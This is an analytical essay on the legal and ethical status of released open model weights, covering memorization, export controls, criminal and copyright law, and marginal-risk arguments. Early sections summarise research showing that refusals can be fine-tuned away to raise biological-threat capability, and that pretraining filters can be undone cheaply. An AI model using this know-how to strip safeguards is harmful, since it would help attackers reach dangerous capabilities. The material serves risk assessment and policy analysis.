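Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Open-weight models scored far below the best closed models on *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals in biology. The best open-weight model scored 47.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%. Even reliable refusals would offer little protection after a release, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

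Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none of them. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it always refused. The altered model, which could also browse the web, scored above the expert level of about 20%. A refusal is therefore poor evidence about what is in the weights, as it was when GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter*.

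They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and more than a million dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version using biology datasets and a web browser, and another on practice hacking problems. The biology version improved considerably but did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking version barely improved.

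OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers accepted this conclusion. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model was already about as good as gpt-oss. The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers gave the extra training only to their own model. But an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did.

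Other developers have since relied on similar comparisons. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", which it defines partly by comparison with other open-weight models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) supports releasing a coding model because the model performed no better than existing ones on chemical and biological tests. These assessments depend on what people could do with the model, not on whether its weights contain a copy of anything.

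### Removing dangerous text before training

A model can't recite or recall a text it wasn't trained on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and kept text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the collection. A gentler version sent some of these documents to a second program to check. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

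The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless topics. Many were easy to guess from the form of the answers, since always choosing the longest one would have been right 46% of the time. On a version that made guessing harder, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing topics, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose knowledge researchers had tried to suppress after training.

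But filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included a scientific abstract, the filtered models could answer questions about it much like the unfiltered one. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine to supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an attacker could simply read the search results. That is reassuring if the danger is access to the text, but less so if the danger is that a model can explain it.

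Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts. No defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Training on deliberately false biology documents didn't help much. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing behaviour such as producing abuse, which takes no specialised knowledge.

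Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as o4-mini, which was trained on all of it. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sensitive personal information and sexual content from Beam's training data, and says it will add filters for individual harms in future models.

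Researchers disagree about how durable even thorough filtering is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) had argued that getting such a dataset is the real obstacle. Its own dataset and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble.

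That obstacle is much smaller for protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models without viral proteins, which made the models worse at predicting them but left their other abilities largely intact. The effect was greatest in the largest models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $80 or less. An attacker would not have to pay experts to write the training data, because public databases hold millions of protein sequences.

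Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried a stronger method on models with up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data and, once every 50 steps, trained the model to predict some of those documents worse. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a twentyfold improvement, but the text needed is still only about as long as 20 copies of the first *Harry Potter* novel, or 0.01% of the model's training data.

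### Export controls and published weights

American export controls come closest to treating released weights as published information. They cover software and technology, but eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* generally exempts unclassified material once it is "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available* confirms that posting on a public website counts. An open-weight model therefore seems to be exempt, whatever it can explain, unless its licence stops people from passing it on.

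The exemption doesn't cover some encryption software, or files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use to make a gun. People run these files rather than read them, as they do with weights. The government could also exclude weights from the exemption but has not done so.

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security. An essay from the Harvard Law Review notes that the rescission also eliminated the control category for weights.

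A year later, the department used export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose weights nobody outside the company was supposed to receive. On 12 June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using them. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Anthropic suspended both models for everybody the next day. Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, saying in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

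Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because it targeted mere use of the models. As a Lawfare analysis explains, the legal position depends partly on whether the controls apply to a model's weights or to the dangerous content it can produce. Controlling the content is a problem, according to the Harvard essay, because before anyone enters a prompt there is only "potential access" to outputs that don't exist yet, and the department itself has said that potential access is not a release. The Munich court took nearly the opposite view of Suno's songs, which it considered communicated to the public before anybody had generated them. The difference makes some sense, since the songs were already in the model, unlike an explanation it has yet to generate.

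The controls had an odd result for safety. They applied to Anthropic, which could filter its models' outputs and withdraw the models within a day. A developer that had already published equally capable weights could have claimed the exemption, even though nobody could have withdrawn those weights. The government might still try to intervene before publication. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned a voluntary system into de facto licensing, although an executive order had ruled out mandatory licences shortly before (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

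### Knowledge and intent

The U.S. criminal statute 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) covers teaching people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about this. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that this is a crime only if the offender intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

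It doesn't matter whether the information is copied or newly worked out. Online distribution also appears to count, since the Congressional Research Service reports that the debate in Congress centred on the internet. But the developer of a general-purpose model would normally not meet either condition. The developer may well expect one of a million downloaders to misuse the model without knowing that a particular recipient plans a violent crime. Someone who fine-tuned a model on weapons and gave it to a person they knew to be planning an attack would be much more likely to meet one.

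Congress took several years to pass the provision, partly because of concerns about free speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that a Justice Department report had found terrorist "cookbooks" readily available. Congress responded by punishing people who spread such information for a violent purpose, not by banning the information. A person with that purpose is liable even if the same instructions are on other websites or in other models.

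Courts have made a similar distinction in civil cases. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the relatives of murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. An appeals court let the suit proceed, largely because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few AI developers would concede that they intended criminals to use their models.

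### Data that can become an image

For child abuse imagery, by contrast, whether the weights contain a copy could be decisive. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2256, a "visual depiction" includes stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". In *United States v. Hockings* (1997), an appeals court held that GIF files are visual depictions even though viewing them requires software.

If an image generator has memorized an abuse photograph, as Stable Diffusion memorized the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, its weights seem to fit this definition. Everyone who downloaded the model would have the image on their computer, and the developer would have distributed it. Such memorization is plausible because LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, linked to more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, according to a 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory. The report doesn't show that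 any model has memorized one of them.

Possessing such an image is a serious crime, and there is no equivalent of fair use. Downloaders are protected mainly by the requirement that they possess it knowingly. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), an appeals court refused to hold a man responsible for images that his browser had saved automatically, because he didn't know about them and couldn't control them. Most people who download a model know even less about what it contains. But this defence would become much weaker if the authorities announced that a particular model could reproduce a known abuse image, because a company that kept the file after that could no longer plead ignorance. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them has a further defence.

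Testing a model for such images is also much harder than testing it for novels, because generating the images could itself be a crime and American law has no general exception for research. An experiment like the one Cooper and colleagues ran on 200 books would therefore be very risky without the authorities' involvement.

Reading "capable of conversion" to cover everything a model could generate would go too far, because owning almost any capable image generator might then be a crime. An image generator can combine things it learned separately, as one did with Darth Vader and a bicycle accident in Telford, so it may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. Courts could avoid this problem by requiring that the weights already store a particular image. The same requirement explains why toothpicks and the digits of pi don't count as containing newspaper articles.

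That would leave models that can produce new abuse images but contain no existing ones. A British bill introduced in 2025 dealt with such models directly, through an offence of possessing software made or adapted to create abuse images. Under such a law, prosecutors don't have to prove that the software contains a copy of anything.

### Published information and free speech

The more closely weights resemble published information, the stronger their claim to protection as free speech under the US First Amendment. The closest precedents are about encryption programs, whose export the government once controlled much like that of weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish one without a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional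 restraint on publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts must also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court applied this idea to the DVD program DeCSS. It held that the program was speech, but upheld the order against the hacker magazine because the order targeted the program's function.

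A developer could argue that weights deserve at least as much protection as source code, because people study and modify them and, if they contain texts, releasing them publishes those texts. A critic could reply that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody composes weights and hardly anyone can read them. The *Bernstein* court also stressed that it was not ruling that all software is expressive.

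In copyright cases, developers say that weights hold statistical patterns and not texts, but in a free speech case they would do better to describe the weights as information they have published. A government that restricts a model because it contains certain statements is restricting speech for its content, which American courts rarely allow. The restriction is more likely to be upheld if the government follows *Corley* and regulates what the model enables people to do.

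Even that argument is less convincing for language models than it was for DeCSS. An encryption program scrambles data and DeCSS unlocks a disc, so a court can separate what the program does from the information it conveys. But a language model's function is to write sentences that people read. Banning models that explain how to make a weapon would ban a function and, indirectly, the explanations.

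Even if weights count as speech, the First Amendment would not protect every release. It doesn't protect images of real children being abused, and it is no general defence to copyright infringement. Treating weights as speech would matter most for dangerous information that is otherwise lawful to publish, which includes much of what the biology tests cover.

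## The ethics of releasing what a model can reproduce

A release can be wrong even if the First Amendment protects it, and may do little harm even if it infringes copyright. People have three main ethical reasons to object to distributing something: it may use an author's work without consent or pay, expose a person's information outside the setting in which they shared it, or help somebody do harm.

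### The author's complaint

A novelist may object that a company used her book to build a product without asking or paying her. That complaint is about training, so it is just as strong if the model memorized none of the book, and publishing the weights hardly changes it. If the model did memorize the book, publishing the weights gives her a further complaint, that the company has passed the book itself on to other people.

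This further complaint is weak if authors are entitled only to their income, because hardly anyone would download Llama 3.1 70B to avoid buying *Harry Potter*. But using someone's work can wrong them even if it loses them no money. A teacher who prints a pupil's private poem in the school newsletter takes away the pupil's choice whether to publish it, even though the pupil loses no sales.

Haviv and colleagues mention a view, associated with the legal scholar Abraham Drassinower, that copying matters only when someone uses a work "as a work", which means communicating it to somebody. On this view, training on a novel doesn't wrong the novelist, but reciting the novel to a reader does. Releasing the weights is somewhere in between, because the developer doesn't directly communicate the novel to anyone but gives every downloader the means to read it. If people can easily extract the book, a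 release seems close enough to communication.

### Information outside its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the best-known account of what is wrong with exposing personal information. Even a critical article, *the danger of contextual integrity*, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains that privacy means information flows in line with the norms of the setting, not that it stays secret. Patients, for example, tell doctors about their symptoms without losing privacy. Five parameters describe a flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes on.

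Suppose the deleted web page with the woman's phone number was the contact list of her children's swimming club.

| | The club's page | A chatbot behind an API | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Private phone number | Private phone number | Private phone number |
| Sender | The club | The developer | The developer, then anyone who passes on the file |
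| Recipients | Mostly other parents | Users whose prompts get past the filter | Anyone who downloads the model |
| Transmission principle | For club business; the club can delete it | The developer can block it | Nobody can delete every copy |

Releasing the weights changes three of the five parameters, and the club's decision to delete the page no longer has any effect. A developer might argue that the number was already public because the page was on the open web, but Nissenbaum rejects the same argument about court records. Anyone could always read the paper files at the courthouse, but putting them online changes who receives them and under what conditions.

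Contextual integrity is harder to apply where no norms exist yet. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) accepts that there may then be no definite answer about whether a flow of information is appropriate, and few people have settled expectations about what a model's weights may contain. *Position* (2025) criticizes researchers who apply the theory to language models without considering the goals and values of the original context. Those goals are fairly clear in the example, since the list lets parents reach each other, and they might stop giving their numbers if strangers could get them. A politician's voting record, by contrast, is meant for everyone, so a model that memorizes it breaches no norm.

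Nissenbaum also asks whether the norms that govern a piece of data are enough to govern what someone can infer from it. A model might infer from a woman's harmless posts that she is ill, and so reveal something she never told anyone.

### When helping is wrong

The author and the woman on the contact list can object even if everyone who downloads the model is harmless, because their complaints are about the content itself. Their permission would remove the objection. With instructions for a weapon, the harm depends on what the recipients can do with them. Permission from their author to copy them doesn't make them any safer, and giving them to people who couldn't or wouldn't use them does no harm.

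The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give an account of when a helper shares responsibility for someone else's wrongdoing. According to the summary in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023), the helper must voluntarily contribute to the wrong. The helper must also believe, or have good reason to believe, that the other person is planning a wrong and that the help will contribute to it.

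A person can contribute to a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. He would have died whatever any one of them did, yet it seems absurd to say that nobody caused his death. Katz argues that each thrower contributed, because each rock was part of what actually killed him. But Katz accepts that when a contribution is tiny, complicity may be only a weak reason against the act.

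To be morally responsible for a harm, a developer must also be able to foresee it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers disagree about whether a person must foresee the particular harm or only that somebody might get hurt. The second view is more plausible here. Someone who drops bricks from a roof onto a busy street is responsible for the injuries even if they can't predict who will be hit. Similarly, the developer of a popular model can foresee that somebody might misuse it without knowing which downloader will.

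Control matters too, but losing it after a release is a poor excuse, because the developer chose to give it up. Intention mostly affects the degree of blame, and few developers share a terrorist's purpose. According to *What is complicity?*, a summary of Lepora and Goodin's account, blame is greatest for helpers who knew what they were doing, acted voluntarily, made an essential contribution and shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

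### A library, an encyclopedia and a locksmith

Three cases show how these principles work together. A library lends a book about explosives, a publisher issues an encyclopedia with one chapter stolen from another author, and a locksmith teaches an evening class. None of them intends harm.

| | Library | Encyclopedia publisher | Locksmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could complain | Victims of a bombing | The chapter's author | Victims of a burglary |
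| Contribution | Supplies one copy | Prints and sells the chapter | Supplies the skill |
| Difference made | Little, if shops sell the book | Hardly matters to the complaint | Depends on what students could learn elsewhere |
| Foreseeable | Some borrower may misuse it | Yes, if a check would have revealed the theft | Some student may misuse it |
| Control | Can refuse a borrower and gets the book back | Until it sells the copies | Can turn students away but can't take the skill back |

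Most people would blame a library for what a borrower does with a book only if the librarian knew the borrower's plan. A publisher that sells a book containing a stolen chapter wrongs the chapter's author, even if the other 999 chapters are its own and no buyer wanted the stolen one. If a contributor deceived the publisher, it may not deserve blame, but it still has to stop selling the chapter and pay the author. An ordinary locksmith's class seems harmless, but a locksmith who taught anyone who walked in how to open every lock in town would be reckless, even before the first burglary.

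A developer that releases weights containing memorized works is most like a publisher that puts a stolen chapter in an encyclopedia. The comparison is imperfect because an encyclopedia lists its chapters, while most people who download a model don't know which books they could extract. Their not knowing reduces the harm to the author, but it doesn't give the developer permission. A developer that keeps its model behind an API is like a publisher that keeps the only copy and answers readers' questions from it. It has still used the stolen chapter, but it can refuse to read it out. Under hosted inference, another company has bought the encyclopedia and answers the questions, so that company decides what to refuse.

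For dangerous knowledge, a locksmith is the better comparison. A developer that offers its model through an API is like a locksmith who advises customers one at a time and can turn away someone who asks about a neighbour's door. An operator of hosted inference is like a locksmith who teaches a course on the same material but chooses their own students. A developer that publishes the weights is like a locksmith who makes the whole course permanently available to everyone, along with a tutor who answers questions.

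The library is more like Hugging Face than like either kind of developer, because it lends things that other people made, although people who download from Hugging Face keep their copies.

### The marginal risk argument

A developer could defend releasing a model's weights by arguing that people might already be able to get the same information elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this idea into a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to that of closed models and older technology such as web search. An assessor identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and defences, and presents evidence of what open models add. The assessor then considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states all assumptions and uncertainties. Six of the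 seven misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked were incomplete by this standard.

As a case for releasing a model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Helping wrongdoers is objectionable only as far as it increases harm.
2. The increase is the difference between what wrongdoers can do with the release and what they could do without it.
3. Without it, they could do nearly as much using existing models and sources.
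4. So the release adds little harm.
5. Its benefits are greater than that harm.

Therefore, the developer may release the model.

Kapoor and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They say their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. In early 2024 they considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which anyone could make by fine-tuning an open image model. Their judgement about vulnerabilities is out of date, since models have become far better at finding them.

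The rock throwers are a counterexample to the first premise, because each of them acts wrongly without increasing the harm. The premise also doesn't cover authors or personal data. Pirated copies of *Harry Potter* are easy to find online, but this doesn't give anyone permission to publish the book. If the swimming club has deleted its page, the model may be the only remaining source of the woman's number, so the marginal harm to her could be large.

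The second premise doesn't specify which existing models count. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with earlier technology, such as that of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies refer to competitors' models. Meta's policy treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be critical by this test.

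Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose a rule allows each release to increase the risk by 5% over the one before. After 50 releases, the risk could be more than eleven times as high, even though every developer has followed the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk before anyone measures marginal risk.

Every developer except the first can use the excuse that the material is already available. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that if two careless laboratories could each start a pandemic, neither is excused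 by the other's carelessness. This example is convincing for accidents, because a second laboratory adds another chance of a leak, but less so for information, because a tenth copy of the same manual adds very little risk.

Even for information, however, the third premise is open to doubt. Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know about the more dangerous model, may find it hard to switch to, or may benefit from combining two models. A release by a famous company could therefore help people who had never heard of an equally capable model from an obscure company.

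It also matters whether the existing model is open. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. That small gap does not by itself show that the release added little, because OpenAI can withdraw the closed model but not gpt-oss. The excuse that a release adds little is much stronger if someone else has already published equally capable weights, because holding back a second model would not remove the first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that no comparison at the time of release can settle how much harm will follow, since other people may fine-tune the model. It recommends repeating the comparison when specified events occur, but if the model is already public, a bad result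 can only influence the next release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers a different reason to take competitors into account, one that doesn't assume small additions are harmless. In February 2026 the company gave up its commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what others did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But this is a poor argument for publishing weights, because the developers with the weakest protections can download them too.

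### Scrutiny and other benefits

The last premise is that the benefits outweigh the harm, and some of the benefits are substantial. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer. People who disagree with a developer about what a model should refuse can modify the model. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, which is often impossible with closed models because companies regularly retire them.

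Open weights are also the best way to find out what models memorize. Cooper and colleagues could hardly have run their more than 3,000 experiments through an API. The public knows much more about the novels Llama has memorized than about those GPT or Claude has memorized, partly because Meta released Llama's weights. It would be unfair to conclude from this evidence alone that Meta behaved worse than its competitors. It would also be a pity if criticism of Llama led other developers to keep their weights private.

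This benefit is a better answer to complaints about a model's dangerous abilities than to complaints about copied text. If outsiders can find those abilities early, they may prevent more harm than the release causes. But a publisher can't excuse a stolen chapter by saying that publication helped people discover the theft. Scrutiny also doesn't always require publishing the weights. A developer could give researchers secure access to the model's probabilities, or test the model on a list of books and publish the results. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines alternatives like these for achieving the aims of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment. Without the weights, though, researchers would need permission from the company they want to investigate,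 and the company could refuse or withdraw it.

### Developers who could have tested

A developer may say that it didn't know *Harry Potter* was in its model. Ignorance often excuses people, but not if they are to blame for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who works at a gym and presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it breaks her arm. If John had thrown away the instructions or ignored a warning sign, his mistake would be a poor excuse. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this kind of earlier failure a "benighting act".

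Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable. Wieland (2020) writes in *Ethics of ignorance* that volitionists blame people only if they were aware that they should have found out more, while attributionists blame them whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A large developer would have trouble using ignorance of memorization as an excuse under either view. Specialists have known about memorization since at least 2021, and Cooper and colleagues note that reports on leading models already include extraction tests. A student who fine-tunes a small model and uploads it may never have heard of memorization, in which case volitionists would excuse the student and attributionists probably would too.

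Suspecting the truth but avoiding confirming it is no excuse either. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man poisons his wife with what he believes is arsenic. He doesn't strictly know that it is, because the chemist who sold it to him often passes off sugar as arsenic, but he is just as guilty as if he had known.

How much testing one can reasonably demand depends on how much computation it takes. Cooper and colleagues' method requires running the model on about 5.4 million tokens to test a novel twice as long as *The Great Gatsby*. A thousand such novels would require 5.4 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so testing the thousand novels would take roughly 0.01% as much computation as the training. Testing 200,000 such books, about as many as in Books3, would take less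 than 3%. But running the model once over all 15 trillion tokens would take about a third as much computation as training it.

A developer therefore has little excuse for failing to notice that its model can reproduce a bestseller, but a much better one if it misses a paragraph from an obscure blog. The woman's phone number is somewhere in between, because the developer can't test for every person by name but can search its training data for contact lists before training.

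A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has a stronger duty to test for memorized text first. If it discovers a memorized novel after release, it can warn people and pay the author, but it can't remove the novel from copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

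## What each classification leads developers to do

Suppose a company has trained a model with 70 billion parameters and wants to publish the weights. It tests the model and finds that it has memorized 50 copyrighted books. Anyone could extract ten of them almost whole with short prompts. The model has memorized the other 40 only in the statistical sense, so nobody could get them out by repeated prompting. The company's next step depends largely on which of four rules the courts apply:

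- **Copy rule**: weights are a copy of everything they have memorized.
- **Easy-extraction rule**: weights are a copy only of works that people can extract with relatively little effort.
- **Output rule**: weights are never copies, and only outputs can infringe.
- **Product rule**: weights are a product, and the developer is liable if it designed or released them carelessly.

The Munich court's reasoning is close to the copy rule. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt the easy-extraction rule but would prefer the output rule. No court has adopted the product rule for weights, but *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for copyright.

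### What can be done about memorization

Removing duplicates from the training data addresses the best-supported cause of memorization, but developers sometimes add duplicates on purpose. Wei and colleagues report that the data for the open model Pythia contained some high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. Meta also gave some high-quality data extra emphasis late in the training of Llama 3. Even a developer that wants no duplicates will struggle to remove all the repeated text from a famous novel, because software can find a second copy of the book more easily than it can find every review and fan site that quotes it.

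Leaving a book out of the training data is more reliable, as the test of Microsoft's Phi 4 suggests. But copyright automatically covers almost everything people write, so a developer that left out every work it had no licence for would lose most of the modern web.

Licensing everything is not realistic either. Lemley and Cooper cite the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, who argues that each book adds so little to a model's value that the cost of negotiating would make licences infeasible. The company in the example could negotiate 50 licences, but it learned which 50 it needed only after training. By then, each publisher could demand nearly the full cost of retraining the model without its book. A licence for an open-weight release would also have to let every downloader copy the book, which a publisher might see as giving the book away.

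Unlearning can leave traces of a work in the model, and fine-tuning can bring back text that the developer thought it had suppressed. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any single item can influence the weights. This gives a statistical guarantee against reproduction, but the guarantee weakens with each additional copy of a text in the training data, so the method is least useful for the books that models memorize best.

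Testing shows a developer where to use the other methods, but it doesn't remove anything itself. Lemley and Cooper's experiments took over a year of GPU time and covered about 0.1% of Books3. A large developer has thousands of GPUs, so it could test for most well-known books, though not for every web page.

### If weights are copies of everything memorized

Under the copy rule, the company needs a licence or a defence such as fair use for all 50 books. An output filter doesn't help, because the copy is in the weights whether or not anyone sees it. Unlearning helps only if it removes even the statistical traces. The company would therefore concentrate on licensing large catalogues before training, removing duplicates aggressively and leaving out famous books whose owners refuse to license them. It still couldn't be sure of complying, because theoretical work cited by Haviv and colleagues suggests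 that a model may have to memorize some of its data to learn at all.

This rule burdens open models most. A closed company copies its weights only onto servers it controls, whereas every download of a released model makes another copy of all 50 books. Lemley and Cooper think this follows from a strict reading of American law but makes little sense as policy, since the way a developer distributes a model doesn't by itself make it more of a problem. They are right about the 40 books that nobody can extract. But the public can read the other ten without any filter, and the developer can't recall them, so it is reasonable to treat their release more severely.

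The copy rule also encourages secrecy. Anyone can test published weights, while a novelist who suspects that a closed model has memorized her book has to get past its filters or persuade a court to order access. If two companies' models have memorized the same 50 books, the company that published its weights is much more likely to be sued. Reed Smith notes that a developer that discloses its training sources may similarly reveal that it had no licence for some of them. A cautious company would withhold the weights unless nearly all its training data was licensed or out of copyright.

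### If only easily extracted works count

Under the easy-extraction rule, the company can ignore the 40 books and deal with the ten. It would search its training data for extra copies of bestsellers, license or leave out a short list of works, and test the finished model for them. Unlearning becomes more useful, because it only has to make a book hard to extract. If the weights are released, the book has to stay hard to extract even when outsiders use beam search or fine-tune the model. Larger models tend to memorize more, so the company might release a small version and keep the large one behind an API.

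It isn't clear how much an output filter would help a developer. If courts look at the service customers use, a good filter makes *Harry Potter* hard to extract, and a company that keeps its weights private can leave the book in them. If courts look only at the weights, the filter is irrelevant. Lemley and Cooper's test applies to the model, but their *de minimis* argument about filters would again favour companies that keep their weights private.

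Extraction methods improve, so one of the 40 books could become easy to extract after release. A careful developer would leave a margin, for instance by treating a book as extractable if 100,000 attempts per passage would be enough, even if courts currently ignore anything that takes more than 100.

### If only outputs count

Under the output rule, a company with an API would spend its money on filters, which are much cheaper than retraining. It would have no copyright reason to remove duplicates from its training data, try unlearning or test the weights, because memorized text creates no liability if it never reaches a user. The ten books would stay in the weights, and anyone who stole the weights could extract them.

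Developers already have reason to work on filters. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes Advocate General Szpunar's advice as a signal that they should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. Articles are among the easier works to filter because, according to Haviv and colleagues, American law protects an article that mainly reports facts only against nearly verbatim copying, so software that looks for matching text will catch most infringements. Protection for a novel is broader and can cover its characters and plot even when the wording is different. Wei and colleagues note that courts apply the similarity test inconsistently and that nobody has turned it into a precise algorithm. Any filter will therefore miss some infringing outputs and block some lawful ones.

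A developer that publishes its weights can't filter outputs, but downloaders produce those outputs, and *Cox* largely protects the developer from liability for what downloaders do. Under the output rule, developers can therefore reduce their risk by filtering outputs or by releasing the weights, and neither requires a model to memorize less. A company with an old model that has memorized many novels might find it safer to publish the weights than to keep selling access.

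Developers would still have some reason to buy licences under the output rule, because it doesn't make training lawful. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected Ross's fair use defence. A developer that copies a database to build a rival to it would want a licence even if its model could never repeat a sentence.

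### If weights are judged as a product

A court applying the product rule would ask whether the company made reasonable choices. Wei and colleagues call their version "fair learning" and base it partly on product liability, where a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design. They would have judges ask whether a particular training decision substantially increased memorization. American judges already consider design in fair use cases. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), for example, Google's case was stronger because its image search showed small, low-resolution thumbnails instead of the full pictures.

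To show how this could work, Wei and colleagues examined Pythia. The creators of its training data had randomly held back some text for testing, so the researchers could estimate how much repeating a source caused the model to memorize it. One of their several measures of memorization was how often the model could complete the next 10 tokens of a passage after seeing 40. That is a weak test for one book, since models can guess short passages, but it is more useful for comparing groups of texts. The choice of sources had not been randomized, so the researchers could find only correlations between that choice and memorization. The best evidence would come from training a second model with different choices, which is usually too expensive.

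Under this rule, the company would remove duplicates, record why it gave some sources extra weight, and test for well-known books, because a court would ask whether it had. It would license the ten books or leave them out if it could do so at a reasonable cost. If the company offered the model only through an API, a filter would count in its favour. A court could reasonably expect more testing, and perhaps unlearning, before the company released the weights, since it can't correct the model later. The same approach could cover models that reveal phone numbers or help people with weapons, where it matters little whether the weights contain a copy.

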